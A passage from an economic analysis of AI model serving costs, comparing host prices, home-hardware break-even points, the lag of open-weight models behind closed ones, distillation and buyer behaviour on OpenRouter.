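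One chip running this model is close to full at 50 requests a second, so a host with a few hundred requests a second can fill its chips almost as well as OpenAI can. OpenAI's much larger volume therefore gives it little cost advantage over newcomers in serving a small model. Large models need more traffic to run efficiently, because each copy occupies many chips and the host has to keep all of them busy. In Erdil's calculations, an efficient set-up for DeepSeek-V3 uses 54 H100s.

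### What competing hosts charge

If Bertrand's argument held for hosts of the same open-weight model, their prices would show the marginal cost of running it. There are certainly enough hosts for that kind of competition. The testing firm Artificial Analysis lists 15 hosts in *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, 14 in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* and eight in *Qwen3.6 35B A3B (Reasoning) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*.

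Hosts' prices vary widely. For the Qwen model, CoreWeave charges $0.13 per million tokens, while Alibaba Cloud, the model's own maker, charges the most at $0.56. Both figures assume a blend of seven cached input tokens to two fresh input tokens and one output token. The three lowest prices for output alone are much closer together, at $0.89, $0.95 and $1.00 per million tokens. Doubleword, another host, also charges $1.00 for immediate answers but only $0.50 for its slowest service. The discount makes sense because idle chips cost money, and a host can save requests that aren't urgent for times when demand is low.

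Hosts of gpt-oss-120b differ in more than price. The table shows six of the 15 hosts, with results Artificial Analysis published in late 2026. A "task" is an average item from the company's own tests, and accuracy is relative to a reference copy of the model.

| Host | Cost per task | Minutes per task | Accuracy | Failed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | $0.07 | 11.0 | 100% | 11.9% |
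| DeepInfra | $0.09 | 86.0 | 98% | 31.6% |
| Crusoe | $0.12 | 4.9 | 100% | 0.0% |
| Google Vertex | $0.21 | 6.3 | 78% | 0.0% |
| Together AI | $0.35 | 16.6 | 81% | 7.3% |
| Cerebras | $0.76 | 0.9 | 92% | 0.7% |

Some of this spread is to be expected in a competitive market. Cerebras costs ten times as much as CoreWeave and finishes in a twelfth of the time, and the two cheapest hosts fail on many requests. But Crusoe is cheaper, faster, more accurate and more reliable than Together AI, which still has customers. Those customers may value something not in the table, such as a contract that covers many models, or they may never have compared hosts. Either way, hosting is less of a commodity than one would expect when every host runs the same weights. The same weights don't guarantee the same answers either, since a host can store them at lower precision to save money or make mistakes in setting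 up the model.

The lowest prices are still useful evidence about cost. In September, CoreWeave's blended price for gpt-oss-120b was 4 cents per million tokens, according to the Chinese edition of Artificial Analysis' comparison, *gpt-oss-120b (High) API 服务商基准测试与分析*. SemiAnalysis estimates that the model costs 3.6 to 5.5 cents per million tokens on an H100, depending on what the host pays for the chip. That estimate assumes eight tokens of fresh input for each token of output, whereas 70% of the tokens in the blended price come from cache. If cached tokens cost nothing to serve and fresh input costs a third as much as output, the blend costs 1.5 to 2.3 cents per million tokens. CoreWeave would then need to keep its chips busy 37% to 56% of the time to cover their cost. Demand rises and falls, so that doesn't leave much room for profit. Erdil, using prices from 2024, similarly found that leading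 hosts charged less than twice what the chips cost to rent.

The Qwen model's prices look much further above cost. CoreWeave charges three times as much for it as for gpt-oss-120b, although it has less than a third of the parameters. With prompts and answers like Patil's, CoreWeave would collect $1.09 for each million output tokens and the two million input tokens that go with them. That would cover the cost of a $2-an-hour chip if the chip were busy 5.5% of the time. Real requests are often longer and cost more to serve, but the gap is so wide that CoreWeave probably has either many idle chips or a good margin. A host's price is therefore best treated as an upper limit on marginal cost, and it may be far above that cost when only a few hosts offer the model.

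OpenAI could be making a profit on GPT-6 Luna, even though its output price of $0.50 per million tokens is lower than any host's price for immediate answers from the Qwen model. With eight tokens of input for each token of output, Luna's prices average 14.4 cents per million tokens. If Luna costs as much to run as gpt-oss-120b does on an H100, OpenAI would keep at least 62% of its revenue after paying for a chip running at full load. SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on MI355X* gives a cost of 1.1 to 1.5 cents per million tokens on AMD's newer MI355X, which would let OpenAI keep about 90%. The true margin could be a good deal smaller, because Luna may be a much larger model than gpt-oss-120b and no chip runs at full load all day. But these figures give no reason to think that prices for the cheapest closed models have fallen to marginal cost.

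### OpenAI's efficiency gains

OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July and credited efficiency gains for the lower price. Its *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), published the day before the cut, describes one of these gains. OpenAI used its larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to rewrite kernels, the small programs that carry out the arithmetic on the chip. Together with other kernel improvements, this lowered the cost of serving by 20%.

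The other number concerns speculative decoding, a way for a model to write more than one token at a time. A small draft model guesses the next several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass, as it would read a prompt. If it accepts four of them, the chip has fetched the main model's parameters once instead of four times. Erdil calculates that when the main model accepts 80% of the guesses, the technique raises the output speed of a 70-billion-parameter model by about two thirds at no extra cost per token. OpenAI already had such a system, and Sol improved the draft model by running hundreds of experiments on it, making token generation more than 15% more efficient.

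If the two gains are independent and apply to everything Luna does, the cost falls to 0.80 / 1.15 = 0.70 of its previous level. This is the 30% saving used in the earlier estimate of Luna's June margin. To match an 80% price cut, other improvements would have had to reduce the cost by a further factor of 3.5. Even the 30% is generous, because better drafting doesn't reduce the cost of reading prompts.

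Better load balancing may explain the rest. OpenAI said that spreading requests more evenly over its machines had "dramatically reduced" costs, but gave no figure. More even loads raise utilisation, and an increase from 20% to 70% would be enough in the cost formula. But in the same post OpenAI described demand as growing faster than computing capacity, so it is unlikely to have been running its chips at only 20% utilisation in June.

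Newer chips alone could in principle have accounted for Luna's price cut. For a large Qwen model, SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost at about 8 cents per million tokens on an H100 and 1 cent on Nvidia's B300, even though a B300 costs almost twice as much per hour. If OpenAI had moved Luna from H100s to B300s that summer, the cost of running it might have fallen by more than its price. But OpenAI reported no such move and described its aim as getting more tokens out of the same hardware.

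The pattern of the price cuts also suggests that efficiency was not the main cause. Faster kernels and better load balancing should make all three GPT-5.6 models cheaper to run, but OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% and the mid-tier Terra's by 20%, and left Sol's standard price unchanged. The engineering gains would support a cut about the size of Terra's. Luna's cut was four times as large, and Luna had the most cheap rivals.

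### What fits on a home computer

The same reasoning applies to a computer under a desk, but there memory is the first obstacle. A model takes up

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8.

Developers usually train models with 16 bits per parameter. Rounding the parameters to 8 or 4 bits, called quantisation, saves memory and speeds up text generation but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

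| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 62 GB | 31 GB | 15.5 GB |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion | 70 GB | 35 GB | 17.5 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 240 GB | 120 GB | 60 GB |

A good consumer graphics card has 24 GB of memory. It can hold the Qwen model at 4 bits per weight, leaving 6.5 GB for the key-value cache and other working data. If the cache were as compact as DeepSeek-V3's, that would be room for about 100,000 tokens of text. Gpt-oss-120b needs a different kind of machine, such as an Apple computer with an M4 Max chip and 128 GB of memory. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues ran it on one for *Intelligence per Watt* (2025).

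Speed at home depends on bandwidth, as in the data centre, which gives mixture-of-experts models a great advantage. Each token from the largest Gemma requires reading all 15.5 GB of the model, so a card that reads 1 terabyte a second can write at most 65 tokens a second. The Qwen model requires reading only its active 1.5 GB per token, so the same card could write more than 600 tokens a second. The M4 Max reads 546 gigabytes a second, so its limits are a little over half as high. Actual speeds are lower, but home users get the full benefit of the small active part because they run only one request at a time.

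### The break-even

Suppose a $2,000 graphics card generates 80 tokens a second and draws 350 watts. That speed is a conservative estimate for the Qwen model, but the 31-billion-parameter Gemma cannot reach it without speculative decoding. Generating a million tokens takes 3.5 hours and uses 1.2 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs $0.18 at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. If the card runs continuously for three years, its purchase price comes to 7.6 cents an hour, or $0.26 per million tokens. The total is $0.45 per million tokens, slightly less than the $0.50 that OpenAI and Anthropic charge for output from their cheapest models.

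Few people use a home computer that way. If the card is in use 10% of the time, the hardware share rises to $2.64 and the total to $2.82. To match the closed models' $0.50, the card has to run for 20 hours a day, generating about 5.7 million tokens. Matching CoreWeave's price of $0.89 for the same Qwen model takes nine hours a day. A card that generated 160 tokens a second for the same price and power draw would match the closed models at about eight hours a day.

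Comparing output prices alone slightly understates the case for the home machine, because the labs also charge for input. With ten tokens of fresh input for each token of output, Luna costs $1.50 per million output tokens. A card that processes input thirty times as fast as it generates output would need only a third more time to handle that input, and would break even at under seven hours a day. Counting input helps the home machine less if most of it comes from Luna's cache, at a tenth of the price.

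Batching changes these results more than any other input. In Signal65's test on the H200, processing eight requests at once produced four times the output of processing one. If the home card gains as much, it would generate 320 tokens a second in total.

| Home card | In constant use | In use 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One request at a time | $0.45 | $2.82 |
| Eight requests at a time | $0.11 | $0.71 |

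Batching cuts the break-even with a $0.50 output price from 20 hours a day to three and a half, but the user still has to need 4 million tokens, or 3 million words, every day. For someone with a fixed amount of work, batching finishes it sooner and saves electricity, but doesn't lower the $2,000 card's cost per token. It saves money for someone who has a large archive to sort or runs many agents side by side, but almost nothing for someone who asks a chatbot forty questions a day.

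The data centre's advantage therefore comes mostly from having many users. The home card costs 13 cents an hour in constant use, including electricity, while an H100 rents for $2 an hour. The H100 costs about fifteen times as much, but in Patil's test it generated 116 times as many tokens because it had hundreds of requests to process. When both kinds of hardware have plenty of requests, the data centre's advantage can disappear. CloudRift's *Blackwell Dominates* compared eight-chip machines on three large open-weight models. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card closely related to its gaming cards, cost $0.90 to $1.29 per million output tokens, while the H100 cost $1.50 to $1.82. Only the newer data-centre chips were cheaper than the workstation cards.

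Energy use shows the same pattern. Saad-Falcon and colleagues proposed a measure called "intelligence per watt", which is a model's accuracy divided by the average power the chip draws while answering. They tested more than 20 models on home and data-centre chips with about a million questions. When both chips ran the same model and answered one question at a time, Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip, scored 1.4 times as high as Apple's M4 Max, a home chip. The B200 also finished sooner, so its accuracy per unit of energy was 1.6 to 2.3 times as high. Batching, or answering many questions at once, had a much larger effect. Data-centre chips delivered 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per unit of energy with 64 questions at once as with one. Together these figures suggest that an answer at home takes roughly 20 to 45 times as much energy as one from a busy data centre, though the batching figure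 may not hold for every chip.

For the best home set-up, the measure improved 5.3-fold from 2023 to 2025, with better models contributing a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7. Better models help hosts just as much, so this progress makes home use more practical but does little to close the cost gap. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also simulated a day of 80 million queries and found that sending the easier ones to small models on home machines could cut costs by 59%, even if the system choosing where to send each query was right only 80% of the time. That saving is relative to sending every query to a model with 235 billion parameters. They note that most of it came from using smaller models, so a buyer could get that part by sending the easy queries to a small model in a data centre.

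### Other reasons to run a model at home

Saving money is a weak reason to buy a graphics card, but it can be a good reason to run a model on one already owned for games or video editing. The owner pays only for electricity, which comes to $0.18 per million tokens in the example and stays below Luna's output price wherever electricity costs under $0.41 per kilowatt-hour. There is also no API bill to run up if a program gets stuck in a loop overnight.

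Privacy matters more to many users. With a local model, a doctor's notes or a client's contract never leave the building, so nobody has to trust a hosting company's promises about how it stores them. The model also works on a ship, or in a factory that keeps its machines off the internet.

Local users also control which version they run. When DeepSeek raised V4 Flash's price and then replaced the model, its API customers had to adapt both times. A company that had downloaded the weights could keep using the model it had tested. It could also choose the precision, whereas a customer of a host may not know why the same model scores 100% of the reference accuracy at one host and 78% at another.

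## How far behind are open-weight models, and how do they catch up?

An open-weight model can hold down the price of a closed one only if it does the same work well enough. The best open-weight models need racks of data-centre chips to run, and they trail the best closed models by three to ten months, depending on the tests. Open-weight models small enough to run on a home computer compete with the labs' cheap models instead, and in the spring of 2026 the gap between those two groups was almost too small to measure.

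### The largest models

Researchers usually express the gap as a time lag. They take an open-weight model's score on a set of tests and find the first day a closed model had scored as high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

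A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi was 52 days behind when Moonshot started selling access to it on 23 October, and 64 days behind when it released the weights on 4 November. The lag also doesn't measure the size of the difference. About three months separate Kimi from both Ergo and Anthropic's current flagship, Fable 5.2, but Kimi is 14 points ahead of Ergo and 31 points behind Fable 5.2.

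Open-weight models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI, whose capabilities index combines many tests. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lag at three months. A Mozilla report also estimated a four-month lag for Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

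The lag looks longer in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured it with a version of Epoch's index built from security tests. The best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place this between GPT-5.4, released in March with a score of 157, and GPT-5.5, released in April with a score of 162. They add that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

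Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a somewhat shorter lag. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI counts back from the open-weight model's release, while Barry counts back from October, so Barry's figure includes the time since GLM-5.3's release.

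CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in security than in overall capability. In its tests, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and about as good at security as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

These disagreements come mostly from the choice of tests. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024. SemiAnalysis, which scored models against the best of their era, found that this model had only just caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo. It also found that no open-weight model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. An estimate of three months therefore applies only to one index, and a buyer whose work is very different from the tests in that index may find a very different gap.

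### Small models against the cheap tier

Few of these leading models can run on a typical home computer. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Even at 4 bits each, they take up 1.5 terabytes, about 60 times the memory of a good consumer graphics card. At the same precision, Ergo's 1.1 trillion parameters need 550 gigabytes, and the 816 billion in Meta's Muse Spark Open need 408 gigabytes. Even the cheap way to run Muse Spark Open at home reportedly takes two Mac Studios, Apple's desktop workstations. For most buyers, open weights at this size mean they can choose which company hosts the model.

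Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that open-weight models small enough to run on one top gaming card, costing under $2,500, could match the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers of small open-weight models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks. Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, *Open-weight models*, has no newer estimate, but the group's capability scores allow a rough one. In February 2026 Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Flash, its hosted version of an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. It scored 144.9, while OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 in April 2025, so the home-sized model was at least ten months behind the frontier. Rounding its weights to 4 bits to fit the card would increase the lag slightly.

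But buyers of Haiku or Luna aren't paying for frontier performance, so the table uses the same Epoch scores to compare Qwen with the closed models it would replace.

| Model | Released | Weights | Score | 
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 146.5 (143.3 to 152.5) |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | March 2026 | Closed | 146.2 (142.7 to 153.8) |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | February 2026 | Open | 144.9 (141.0 to 151.4) |
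| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | Closed | 143.1 (140.2 to 149.3) |
| GPT-5 Nano | August 2025 | Closed | 141.0 (137.1 to 147.5) |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Open | 140.8 (135.3 to 148.0) |

At the bottom of the market, open-weight models hardly lagged behind closed ones. Qwen 3.5 Flash came out three weeks before GPT-5.4 Nano and scored about the same. OpenAI's own open-weight gpt-oss-120b matched GPT-5 Nano, which OpenAI released two days later. The ranges in brackets show the uncertainty of each score, and they all overlap. That doesn't prove the models are equal, but it means Epoch's tests give no clear reason to prefer the closed ones.

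Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna came out six months or more after the newest models in the table, so this is parity with the generation they replaced. Both are probably well ahead of that generation. Open-weight models have improved too. Franzen lists the October version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which sells at cheap-tier prices, among the leading models that Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook on Artificial Analysis' main index. The list also includes GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship at the time. V4.1 Flash is therefore unlikely to be far behind Luna, but this doesn't prove that a 35-billion-parameter Qwen still keeps up.

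In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk in favour of local models, Osman (2026) predicted that in roughly 18 months a single gaming card would run a model as good as GLM-5.2. If CAISI is right that GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.2, this forecast puts home computers at least a year and a half behind the closed frontier, a longer lag than Epoch's range.

### Training small models for longer

Training a small model on more text can improve it. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that a fixed training budget produces the best model at about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio known as the Chinchilla rule. That rule ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A developer who expects many users does better to train a smaller model for longer, because the developer pays for the extra training once and saves money on every token the model processes.

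Epoch found that training data per active parameter in open-weight models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that recent models used 20 times the optimal amount under the Chinchilla rule. That is about 400 tokens per parameter, or 3.2 trillion tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the same compute could instead have trained a model with 36 billion parameters on 0.7 trillion tokens. The larger model would be better by the Chinchilla rule, but each token it processed would cost four and a half times as much.

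Open developers also save work by building on what others publish. Anyone can study DeepSeek's designs for shrinking the key-value cache, or take a released model and train it further. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by further training Kimi K3, which it had released in July, and a rival could have started from the same weights.

### Distillation, step by step

Distillation lets a developer learn from a model whose weights it doesn't have. The model that gives the answers is called the teacher, and the one in training is the student. The process usually goes like this:

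1. The developer collects prompts that exercise the skill it wants, such as fixing faults in programs.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, with the teacher's working if the provider shows it.
3. It discards bad answers, for example by running the programs or checking the sums.
4. It trains the student to reproduce the remaining answers token by token.
5. It tests the student and collects more prompts of the kind it got wrong.

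In the fourth step, training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce

*L* = −Σ log *q*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *x* is the prompt, *y*ₜ is the teacher's *t*-th token and *q* is the probability the student gives that token after seeing everything before it. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.9, the token adds 0.11 to the sum. At a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. A developer with the teacher's weights can also use the probabilities the teacher gave to all the tokens it didn't choose, which teaches the student more from each answer. Most users of a closed model see only the text.

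This is much cheaper than discovering the answers independently, since the student gets a worked solution to a problem it might otherwise have failed hundreds of times. The method has become less effective for agents, the programs that work through long tasks with tools. The Interconnects newsletter essay *What comes next with open models* explains that a developer could once train on a teacher's whole answer. For agents, the valuable part is the practice environment, such as a software project with a bug and a way to check the fix. A lab doesn't reveal that environment when it answers a customer's request.

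### The dispute over copying

OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from training competing models on their outputs. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing so, and in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of distilling Claude on a large scale. The labs object that they pay for the research, while a rival can get part of the result for the price of some API calls and then give it away.

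DeepSeek has replied that it did not deliberately train its R1 model on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages it used contained text written by OpenAI's models. Defenders of open models also point out that distillation is a standard method that frontier labs use to make their own small models, and that those labs trained on other people's writing without asking. That last point is a fair charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't address the breach-of-contract complaint.

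The dispute's effect on prices depends on how much distillation helps open models catch up. Interconnects says that it "helps a bit in quality", and that the open developers' progress on much smaller budgets is remarkable anyway. If so, a complete ban on distillation would lengthen the lag but not restore the labs' old prices. Models already trained by distillation are also still available for download.

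### Fine-tuning for one job

A buyer with one repetitive task doesn't need a model that has caught up in general. It can take a small open-weight model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of that task. A common way to do this cheaply is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves each block of the model's parameters, *W*, unchanged and adds a small correction:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

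Suppose *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million parameters. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, the correction has 131,072 parameters to train, less than 1% as many. A company can keep one copy of the model in memory with a separate correction each for invoices, complaints and contracts.

Interconnects argues that such models could take over work that agents now repeat tens or hundreds of times, at ten times the speed and a hundredth of the cost of the best closed models. Price cuts in 2026 have removed much of the incentive to use them. Output from GPT-6 Luna costs a fortieth as much as output from Claude Opus 5.5, and Luna needs no training data or engineer to set up.

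Some narrow jobs need no fine-tuning either. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) needed a model to check hundreds of thousands of factual statements against reference texts. They tried seven open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and chose a Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, small enough for a home graphics card. It agreed with human judges 80% of the time, among the best results of the seven, although they tested it on only 200 statements.

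### Do equal scores mean equal work?

Makers of open-weight models publish comparisons that favor their models, but an outside test of Kimi K3.1 Pro came close to its maker's claim. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot's own benchmarks showed the model about level with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and that Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, between GPT-6 Astra's 53 and Opus 5.5's 58.

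A harder problem is that public tests become less reliable over time. Once the questions are on the web, they can end up in training data, accidentally or deliberately, and developers can train on very similar ones. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* found that open-weight models were four to six months behind the closed frontier on nine public benchmarks, but eight to ten months behind on eight benchmarks with private questions. The sample is small, about 110 scores in all. Still, the difference is about what one would expect if open developers tuned their models to public tests more than closed labs did. Another possible explanation is that the private tests happen to cover skills that closed labs care more about.

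Open-weight models also did worse than closed ones when Epoch tested six models on 11 tasks of the kind its staff do, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports. None of the models reliably met Epoch's standards. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding and data analysis, but the open-weight models struggled even with those.

Epoch ran some of its tests through Together AI, one of the less accurate hosts of gpt-oss-120b. Poor hosting would bias the comparison in the other direction, making the open-weight lag look longer than it is, though a buyer who uses the same host would also get less accurate results.

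Open-weight models also have a reputation for using more tokens to reach the same answer, which would offset the savings from a low price. *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴* (송, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro does write long answers and is slow. But an average task cost $2.11, compared with 2.8 times as much on Opus 5.5. Kimi's price per token is half that of Opus, so its cost advantage per task was larger than the price list suggests. For buyers, the drawback of the longer answers is the extra wait.

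### What small models know

Facts take up room in a model, so cheap models might be weakest at recalling them. To test this, Giordano and Razniewski gave 20 models the names of 500 subjects from Wikipedia and asked for every fact they could give about each one, as short statements such as "Dresden, located in, Germany". They then checked samples of the answers against Wikipedia and up to 20 web pages per subject.

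Each model got two marks. Precision, *P*, is the share of its statements that the sources support, and recall, *R*, is the share of the facts in the sources that it stated. The overall score combines them:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

A model has to do reasonably well on both to score highly. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.340 and gpt-oss-120b 0.279, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.213. A million output tokens cost $0.42 from DeepSeek V3.2 and $0.17 from gpt-oss-120b, compared with $5 from Haiku. Two models that fit on a home graphics card, Qwen 3.5 27B at 0.243 and Gemma 3 27B at 0.224, also scored slightly higher than Haiku. GPT-5 Mini, another cheap closed model, did better than Haiku at 0.311, above gpt-oss-120b but below DeepSeek.

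Haiku lost because it gave few facts, although most of them were right. Its precision was 77.4% and its recall 12.4%. Every open-weight model had lower precision, so a buyer who prefers a short answer to a false one might well choose Haiku. Haiku's parameters may also hold more facts than its answers included. Claude Opus 4.6 left 90 of the 500 subjects blank and scored 0.286 on its lowest effort setting, but left 15 blank and scored 0.438 on its highest, although its parameters were the same on both settings.

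The tendency to say more is a drawback when a model is asked about something that doesn't exist. Giordano and Razniewski asked three models about 100 made-up things, such as the Gulf of Varennes. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced 213 statements about 22 of them, and DeepSeek V3.2 produced 1,944 statements about 43. They didn't ask Haiku these questions.

The study supports the claim that open-weight models had caught up with the cheap tier on factual recall, but it is weaker evidence about value for money than it was when Haiku cost $5. If Haiku 5.5 recalls facts at least as well as Haiku 4.5, a buyer now gets that level of recall for $0.50, only 8 cents more than DeepSeek V3.2 costs.

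Size matters more than openness here. Among the ten open-weight models, the score had a correlation of 0.81 with the logarithm of the parameter count. In the Gemma 3 family, it rose from 0.093 at 4 billion parameters to 0.203 at 12 billion and 0.224 at 27 billion. A company that needs reliable facts from a small model, open or closed, should give it reference documents to consult.

### Will open-weight models keep up?

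The best evidence that the gap has closed came in October 2026, when Kimi K3.1 Pro scored three points below the leading closed model on Artificial Analysis' main index. Willison noted that no open-weight model had done so well against the frontier before. Kimi's lag at release was 64 days, the shortest that Raschka mentions. Yet *How far behind are open models?*, from around spring 2026, found that the gap had been smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

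By early December, Kimi had fallen from its October position to 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Artificial Analysis changes the tests in this index from time to time, which may account for some of the gap, but Anthropic and OpenAI had also both released new flagships since October. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* had predicted that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on that date, the same day Raschka measured the 93-day lag. Dborin founded Doubleword, which makes its money by hosting open-weight models.

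The newsletter Interconnects predicts that the gap will grow because frontier work is moving into fields such as law and healthcare, where the material isn't on the public web and practice environments are expensive to build. Its *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed labs may be able to train directly on feedback from their users, which developers that give their weights away mostly don't get. These are good reasons to expect a longer lag on difficult professional work, but they have little bearing on tasks like tagging emails. Interconnects expects open-weight models to take a growing share of such repetitive jobs.

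Funding is the more serious threat to open-weight models. Staying near the frontier costs billions of dollars, and according to Interconnects, few companies have a commercial reason to spend that much and then give the model away. Nvidia has one because it sells the chips. Moonshot and Z.ai earn some money from subscriptions to their coding services, which many customers find easier than running the models themselves. Moonshot was also the only seller of Kimi K3.1 Pro for its first twelve days, at the same price as GPT-6.1 Sol. It is unclear whether such income can pay for the next model. But open-weight releases showed no sign of stopping at the end of 2026. Amazon, for example, released Ergo's weights on 1 December.

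If open-weight releases stopped, the pressure on the cheap tier would fade slowly. Buyers whose tasks stay the same could keep using the weights already released, but the labs would win back those who want more from a cheap model each year. OpenAI's cheapest model gained about 5 points on Epoch's index in the seven months from GPT-5 Nano to GPT-5.4 Nano. At that rate, a small open-weight model level with the cheap tier when releases stopped would be about 9 points behind after a year, slightly more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

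## Do buyers switch to the cheapest adequate model?

In 2025 most buyers on the OpenRouter marketplace paid for closed models, although open-weight models with the same test scores cost about 90% less. By November 2026 Chinese models, most of them cheap, were processing more than half of the marketplace's tokens. This shift suggests that models are becoming a commodity, although expensive ones still accounted for a large part of the spending and OpenRouter's customers can switch more easily than most companies.

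### A discount that few buyers took

Demirer and colleagues got the price, speed and daily tokens of hundreds of models from OpenRouter's public pages. Those pages don't show what each firm buys, so for their findings on firms they used data from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which show each customer's daily use of every model from July 2023 to June 2025. They measured capability with Artificial Analysis' index, which covered 87% of OpenRouter's tokens.

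To compare models of equal capability, Demirer and colleagues regressed the logarithm of a model's input price on its capability score and whether its weights were open, controlling for its age, maker and maximum prompt length. Across 152 models, open weights lowered the logarithm by 2.00, so an open-weight model cost e^−2.00, or about 13%, of the price of a closed model with the same score. They kept the figure of about 90% in the 2026 *Journal of Economic Perspectives* version, which uses only the OpenRouter data.

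Despite the discount, open-weight models never reached a majority of tokens in 2025. Their share rose from about 25% in January to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. The original paper's introduction gives the share as consistently below 30%, but its own chart has higher figures for the summer. Two other studies of OpenRouter produced different figures. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found an average of 21% from May to September, and *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found about a third by late 2025. The figures probably differ because each team classified models and counted free use differently. Open-weight models' share of revenue was much smaller, at only 4% by Nagle and Yue's calculation.

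### How buyers chose in 2025

Buyers were willing to try new models. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 processed about 60% of its tokens that month, up from about 30% in September. None of the ten existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in the year.

Much of this turnover, though, came from customers upgrading within one lab's family of models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost very little. The release of the cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash, by contrast, added new use without visibly taking any from rivals. This might suggest that cheap models are not interchangeable, since a good new one would otherwise take customers from the others, but in a market growing this fast, a rival can lose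 share without its token count falling. This part of the study replaces Fradkin's earlier *Demand for LLMs* (2025), which examined substitution among the leading closed models.

Buyers also sent most of their tokens to models well below the frontier. On an index where the best model scored above 0.7 in December 2025, half of all tokens went to models scoring 0.44 or less, and 90% to models scoring about 0.6 or less. The models used for translation averaged 0.32, and those used for programming averaged 0.51. Buyers paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens for translation and, surprisingly, $0.16 for legal work, compared with $1.40 for search-engine optimisation.

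As the price of a given level of ability fell, however, these buyers moved up to better models rather than simply seeking the lowest bill. Over the year, the median score rose from 0.30 to 0.44, while the average input price stayed near $1 per million tokens. The standard for an "adequate" model therefore rises over time, and a lab can't keep customers for its cheap models just by cutting the price of last year's model.

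In the Azure data, more than half of firms used only one model in a given month. The share using several rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025, but most of those firms still used one model for over 90% of their work. Demirer and colleagues think these firms were trying out alternatives rather than matching each task to a suitable model. A firm that sent every task to the cheapest model able to do it would usually need more than one. The data may overstate firms' loyalty to a single model, because Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models at the time. A company that used GPT on Azure and Claude on Amazon's cloud would have appeared to use only one.

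### Two estimates of price sensitivity

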